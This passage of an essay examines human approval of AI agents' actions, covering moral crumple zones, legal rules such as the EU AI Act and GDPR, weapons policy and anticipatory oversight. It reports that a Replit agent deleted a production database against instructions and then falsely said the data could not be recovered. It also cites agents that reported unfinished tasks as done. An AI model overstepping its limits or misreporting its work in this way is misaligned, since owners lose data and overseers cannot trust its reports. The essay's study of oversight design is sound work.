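Even if an official catches few mistakes, her approval might still settle who is responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains how this can go wrong. She compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had little control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it.

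One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident.

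Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the crew in control. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. He had enough information to recover, so the crew deserved some of the blame. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, and had to fly this one by hand just after its speed sensors had failed. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them on other planes.

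Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes.

Sign-off makes it particularly easy to blame the operator, because it leaves a record that a named person approved the action that did the harm. In 2015, Tesla proposed having drivers use the turn signal to "sign off" on each lane change that its cars made by themselves. A driver who signaled without looking would be careless. But if he had to approve hundreds of lane changes and nearly all of them were safe, Tesla would have had good reason to expect that carelessness.

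An approver can still be to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Police said the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been streaming a television show on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some blame, but, as with the problem of many hands, her share does not reduce the blame deserved by those who relied on one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did the driving.

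Crootof and colleagues suggest that the human in an automated system may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Suppose the benefits office asks its official to approve 400 stopped payments a day, shows her only the agent's summary, and questions her whenever she refuses one. She lacks the time and the information, and has little real power. If she approves stopping the mother's payment, she makes a mistake that almost anyone in her position would make.

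The director chose the daily quota and decided what the official would see. Published studies show how quickly people stop noticing dangerous requests, so the director could have foreseen that the reviews would fail. Adding the official's signature does not make the director less responsible for the agent. If the director added it mainly to shift the blame, that is worse, because the office has then wronged its employee as well as the family.

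### A decision from a person

Approval might still matter to the family if it meant that a human had considered their case. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In the stronger version, a human's involvement is respectful in itself. In the weaker one, it is valuable because of what the human does, such as taking account of unusual circumstances or listening to objections.

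An official who spends four seconds on a file satisfies neither version. She has not considered the mother as a person, and she has no time to learn about the back pay. Her click also could not count as the personal judgment that an accusation of fraud needs. On the weaker version, the family would probably gain more from an official who will hear their objection before the money stops than from one who silently approves the decision.

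Token approval can even leave people worse off. A 2021 study cited by Crootof and colleagues found that the more AI was involved in a legal decision, the less legitimate people considered it. An office can therefore make a decision look more legitimate by adding a human who contributes nothing. A family that believes an official has studied its case may be less likely to challenge the result.

Some people who no longer approve an agent's every step still make this kind of decision themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, who uses the automated check in every session but does not let it approve emails or messages to other people. He says he does not like Claude to act on his behalf when he is "communicating with another person". A lower error rate would not answer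 this objection, because it is not about the check missing mistakes.

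## Which AI actions should need a human's approval

Magnussen approves messages to other people himself, which is a workable way to separate actions that need human approval from those that do not. Other principals also need to decide which actions require approval, because reviewers who have to approve everything soon stop noticing the dangerous ones.

People can be involved in ways other than approving each action. Someone can approve the agent's plan, or the policy it will apply to many cases, before it starts. People affected by the agent's decisions can have a right to appeal to a human. A rule can also require a person to make the decision and allow an AI only to give advice.

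### Matching the safeguard to the danger

Requiring a human to approve each action makes most sense when the harm would be severe or irreversible. Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when a catastrophe is possible, and such actions are usually rare enough for her to examine them properly. But the principal can often make the action reversible instead. In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did. Backups that an agent cannot change or delete protect the owner even when a reviewer approves the wrong deletion. The agent's false report is also a reason not to let agents decide which of their own actions are reversible.

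An action can be reversible for the principal but not for others. The benefits office can restore a payment with a few keystrokes, but by then the mother may have fallen behind on her rent.

Reviewing each action is less useful when nobody can foresee what kind of harm the agent might cause. The reviewer does not know what to look for, and every step may seem harmless by itself. It is better to have someone approve the plan and to restrict what the agent can access, so that any unexpected harm is small. If an office cannot limit the harm, it should not delegate the work until it knows more about how the agent fails. For example, it could have a new agent work only on copies of old files for three months before giving it real ones.

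Human judgment is worth adding where it would often be better than the agent's. Disagreement alone doesn't show that it is better, since people who overrule software are sometimes right and sometimes prejudiced. An office can test this by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers, then investigating the disagreements. If staff do better mainly on cases with irregular pay, the office can send them those cases and leave the rest to the agent. Sometimes neither the staff nor the agent has the crucial fact. The mother knows that the large sum was back pay, so a chance to explain this to someone would help her more than a second reading of her file.

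If one error would repeat across many cases, people should approve the method and test it, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern. Suppose the benefits office's agent makes a mistake that affects 2 percent of files. If staff examine 200 files chosen at random before the agent goes live, the probability that none of them contains the mistake is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

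or about 2 percent. At half an hour per file, the test takes 100 hours, far less than a one-minute look at every file the agent can process in a night. But the staff have to look carefully, because if they recognise only half the mistakes they see, the chance of missing the problem rises to 13 percent. A sample of this size would also nearly always miss a fault that affects one file in 10,000, so the office still needs appeals to catch rare mistakes.

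When an agent exercises power over people, someone accountable should have approved the rule it applies, and the people subject to that rule should be able to read it and contest how the agent applied it to them. This holds even if the agent's decisions are accurate. An appeal afterwards is enough for a parking fine, but if the agent can take away someone's food money, the hearing should come before it does so.

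A few acts, such as apologising or condemning someone for a crime, need a human to perform them. Delegating the decision itself to an AI should be banned, though an AI may gather evidence or suggest wording. A human's sign-off is enough only if that person has made the judgment their own.

These criteria can conflict. Stopping a family's payment is serious enough to require individual approval, but an agent can propose far more stops than officials can review. In that case, the office should stop only as many payments as its officials can properly review. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, ten officials working eight-hour days can do 240 a day. If the agent proposes 2,000 a day, the office has to hire more people or let most of those payments continue.

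### What current rules require

Few current rules require a human to approve every action, even for AI that lawmakers consider dangerous. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the law classifies as "high-risk", including many used in hiring and in deciding who gets public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The developer must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

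Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval of particular decisions only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. If a type of system was on the market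 before its start date, developers can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless they change its design significantly.

Once it applies, Article 14 will give officials useful powers. But an official with all of them could still spend only four seconds before approving a stopped payment. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

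Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two exemptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. This is close to the right of appeal that people should have when power is exercised over them.

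An office might add a token reviewer to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions. European data protection authorities have advised that a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. National governments seemed unwilling to accept this, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of their common position left the change out. They agreed on a final position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating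 stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on the final law were still to come, so the old Article 22 remained in force.

California has a stricter rule for health insurers. SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids them to let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision. The ban covers decisions that could harm a patient but does not mention approvals. It also reflects the possibility that a doctor will understand an unusual patient better than software that compares the patient with others.

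But requiring a doctor to decide does not ensure that the doctor considers the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect an insurer's AI, but an inspection would not show how long a doctor spent on a file, so regulators would also need to check a sample of denials.

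American policy on weapons relies mostly on approval in advance. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before soldiers use them, but the directive does not require anyone to approve each target. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. The Pentagon can waive the reviews for urgent military needs and can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted its own limits in its contract.

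Governments have come closest to banning delegation to AI in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack. A president whose only information came from faulty AI could start a war by mistake even while fully in control of the decision.

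### The Geneva conference

The AI Act does not cover military systems, and no treaty requires a human to approve a strike. In November 2026 the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent five days in Geneva discussing whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

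*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the supporters had dropped the word "protocol" and would have settled for negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by about 3:30 the text contained neither.

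On November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". Løvold, who clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, thinks they will now have to pursue it elsewhere.

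Governments have gone outside this convention before. In 1996, after its talks on landmines had produced only weak rules, those that wanted a ban began separate negotiations, and they had the Ottawa treaty ready to sign the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might influence what other armies consider acceptable, but it would probably not bind the countries that objected in Geneva. For now, whether a person approves a strike depends mainly on each army's own policy.

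### Setting the rules beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight* for agents that work too fast for anyone to approve each action. The principal writes down rules before the agent starts, inspects its work afterwards and then revises the rules. Managers have long supervised staff in a similar way, though they could leave more of the rules unstated.

The written rules cover four kinds of content. The director of the benefits office might write:

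- as the purpose, to recover money from families who were not entitled to it, without reducing what anyone else receives;
- as the limits of the agent's authority, that it may read payroll records and write to families but may never stop a payment;
- as considerations to weigh in unclear cases, that a month without food money is worse than recovering an overpayment a month late;
- as conditions for escalation, that a case goes to an official if a family's income rose in only one month, and that the agent pauses if it flags more than 200 families in a day.

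The escalation conditions restore human approval for particular actions, but only where the office expects it to be useful. Staff then inspect the agent's records to find what the office forgot to write down. They compare the records with the rules and look for patterns that no single case reveals, such as an AI secretary repeatedly turning away students. They might do this briefly every day and more thoroughly every few months, with help from the people the decisions affect.

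Baum and colleagues describe four ways this can fail. In a *specification failure*, the principal writes inadequate rules, for instance by leaving out what should happen to a family's money during the checks. In a *translation failure*, the rules are adequate, but the system does not turn them into a form the agent can follow. For example, the director's warning about unusual income might become a crude instruction to ignore any change below $500. In a *compliance failure*, the system carries the rule over correctly, but the agent breaks it. In an *inspection failure*, nobody properly compares what the agent did with the rules.

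The principal must answer for bad rules and for records that nobody read. The company that provides the system must answer for translation and compliance failures, and for records that no human could understand. This division is more useful to the family than a signature on their file, because they can take their questions to whoever could have prevented the mistake.

Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal fits Article 14, which requires effective oversight without requiring it for each action separately. They admit that written rules and regular inspections can become mere formalities. An institution such as the benefits office would also have to decide which staff write the rules and which are accountable for the results.

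Another weakness is that staff learn from mistakes that have already hurt someone. This is tolerable when an AI wrongly declines a meeting, but it would be wrong for an army to learn this way which people its drones should spare. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft rules on simulated agents first, which helps as long as the simulation includes the situations that cause problems.

They also doubt that current agents are ready. Their proposal requires a system that preserves the reasons behind the rules, keeps records that people can read, and adopts revisions quickly. They cite tests of working agents that sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead an inspector who relied on those reports. They conclude that the principal should wait if a high-risk use needs anticipatory oversight that the technology cannot yet support.

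That seems right for agents that would act alone on important matters. But some rules work without the agent's cooperation. If the payment system rejects every stop command that comes from the agent, the rule against stopping payments holds even if the agent badly misunderstands it. A principal should enforce the most important limits this way and give the agent discretion only where the office can tolerate mistakes.

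### Eight actions

The table applies the criteria to eight actions. It assumes that the agent works about as well as current ones do.

| Action | Main concerns | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a test file | None, if it really is a test file | No approval; access only to the test folder |
| Deleting a production database | Severe and perhaps irreversible harm | Approval of each deletion; backups the agent cannot reach |
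| Sending a routine email | One error repeated in many messages | Approval of the policy; a person decides on any apology |
| Paying a large invoice | Severe loss that is hard to recover | Approval of each payment above a set amount |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Power over people; repeated error; a human may judge better | Approval of the criteria; checks on a sample of rejections; a right of appeal |
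| Stopping a benefit | Power over people; severe harm to the family; repeated error | Approval of the method; a hearing before the money stops; individual approval if the family disagrees or does not reply |
| Sentencing | Condemnation depends on a human; severe harm | A ban on delegating the decision to imprison; a right of appeal |
| Lethal strike | Irreversible harm; a human may notice what software misses | Approval of each attack, except in some kinds of defence |

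For the first two rows, the agent must not decide which kind of deletion it is making, because an agent that mistakes a production database for a test file will see no reason to ask for approval. The first row therefore relies on restricting the agent's access.

When a person reviews an invoice, it matters what they check. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man posed as a supplier to Google and Facebook, and employees sent him more than $100 million on invoices that looked genuine. Anyone approving a large payment should compare it with the original order and, if the bank details have changed, call the supplier on a number already on file.

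Having a person approve every decision about job applicants would be a poor use of people's time. A recruiter who has to confirm 500 rejections in an afternoon will rarely overturn one. She could do more by studying 20 of them closely, including applicants the agent ranked very low, and by answering those who ask for another look. If she finds that the agent rejects people for employment gaps caused by illness, she can correct the criteria for everyone.

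### Stopping a benefit

Stopping someone's benefit is one of the two hardest cases in the table because each obvious safeguard has a gap. Officials cannot carefully approve thousands of these decisions. A right of appeal protects only people who use it, and under Robodebt some letters went to old addresses. Approving the method in advance would catch a common mistake but not an unusual one.

The office can combine these safeguards by basing the amount of human attention each case gets on the family's reply. The agent writes to the family to explain the mismatch, and payments continue in the meantime. If the family agrees that it no longer qualifies, no official needs to study the file. If it disagrees, an official hears its explanation. If it doesn't reply, an official has to check with the employer before stopping payments. Officials then spend their time on the disputed and unanswered cases,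 where a mistake is most likely to go uncorrected.

The main objection is that this wastes public money. Suppose the agent flags ten families who each receive $400 a month, and eight of them are not entitled to it. Waiting a month costs the office $3,200, while stopping all ten payments at once would leave two eligible families without food money. Most people would probably accept that cost. It is harder to accept if the agent flags 100 families and is right about 99 of them, because the office would then pay out $39,600 during the wait to protect one family.

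Even so, the office has better ways to save the money than letting the agent stop payments by itself. It could shorten the wait to ten days, or hire enough officials to handle replies promptly. It can also recover some of the overpayments later.

Waiting for a review before recovering overpaid benefits can hurt the family the review is meant to protect, because the family may keep receiving money it is not entitled to and end up with a larger debt. If the review takes a month and the family has told the truth, the office should bear the cost of that month's overpayment. A family that deliberately hid its income has a weaker claim to this relief, but a human should make that accusation.

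### A lethal strike

No later hearing can undo a strike, so the case for having a human approve each attack is strong. A commander who wants to destroy an enemy fuel store usually has time to ask someone to check a live picture of the street. That person might see a man walking past and wait until he has gone. This works only if the reviewer has a current view of the target, enough time to study it and permission to refuse.

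The most serious objection is that delay can itself cost lives. Suppose a rocket launcher is shelling a town and a drone has found what its software classifies as the launcher. Waiting for approval will save lives on average only if

p × d × N > r × t

where p is the chance that the software has picked the wrong target, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, N is the number of people a mistaken strike would kill, r is the number of people the launcher kills per minute, and t is the length of the review in minutes.

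If the launcher kills one person every ten minutes, an average of 0.2 people die during a two-minute review. If there is a 10 percent chance that the target is actually a bus with 20 people on board, and the reviewer would notice half the time, the review saves one life on average and is clearly worth the delay. If the chance of a mistake is only 1 percent, the review saves an average of 0.1 lives, fewer than are lost during the delay. The same is true if the chance of a mistake is 10 percent but the reviewer is so rushed that she notices only one mistake in twenty.

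This arithmetic counts all deaths equally. Many people think it is worse to kill the passengers on a bus than to fail to save as many people from the enemy, which would justify a longer delay. People who believe that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity would object whatever the numbers. The numbers are also uncertain, and the estimate of p may come from people who want to use the weapon. An army that relies on the objection should therefore have evidence from conditions like those in the town that its software rarely makes this mistake.

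Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a system fire without a human approving each shot. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a human who has to confirm every interception may do so too late. A hurried human decision can also be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as an enemy missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

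These disasters suggest that a minute's review under attack adds little protection, whether the machine or the crew makes the first mistake. Human decisions are more useful before the attack, when people have time to think. They can choose where and for how long the defence system may fire by itself, keep civilian flights away, and restrict the system to targets that move like missiles. If they cannot keep aircraft carrying people out of the area, they have much less reason to let the system fire by itself.

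An enemy can also jam the radio link that carries an approval, which is one reason armies want drones that can attack without one. A drone that needs approval and cannot get it must abandon the attack, and soldiers may die because the target survived. In a town, an army should usually accept that risk, because the drone may meet people whom nobody considered when planning the attack. Against a warship far from other shipping, a commander could reasonably approve the target, the area and a short period beforehand, since a reviewer would be unlikely to see anything later that would change the decision.

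The argument from delay also applies to nuclear weapons, since a leader may have only minutes before incoming missiles land. But a mistaken launch could kill millions, so even a small chance that someone like Petrov will recognise a false alarm justifies a long delay.
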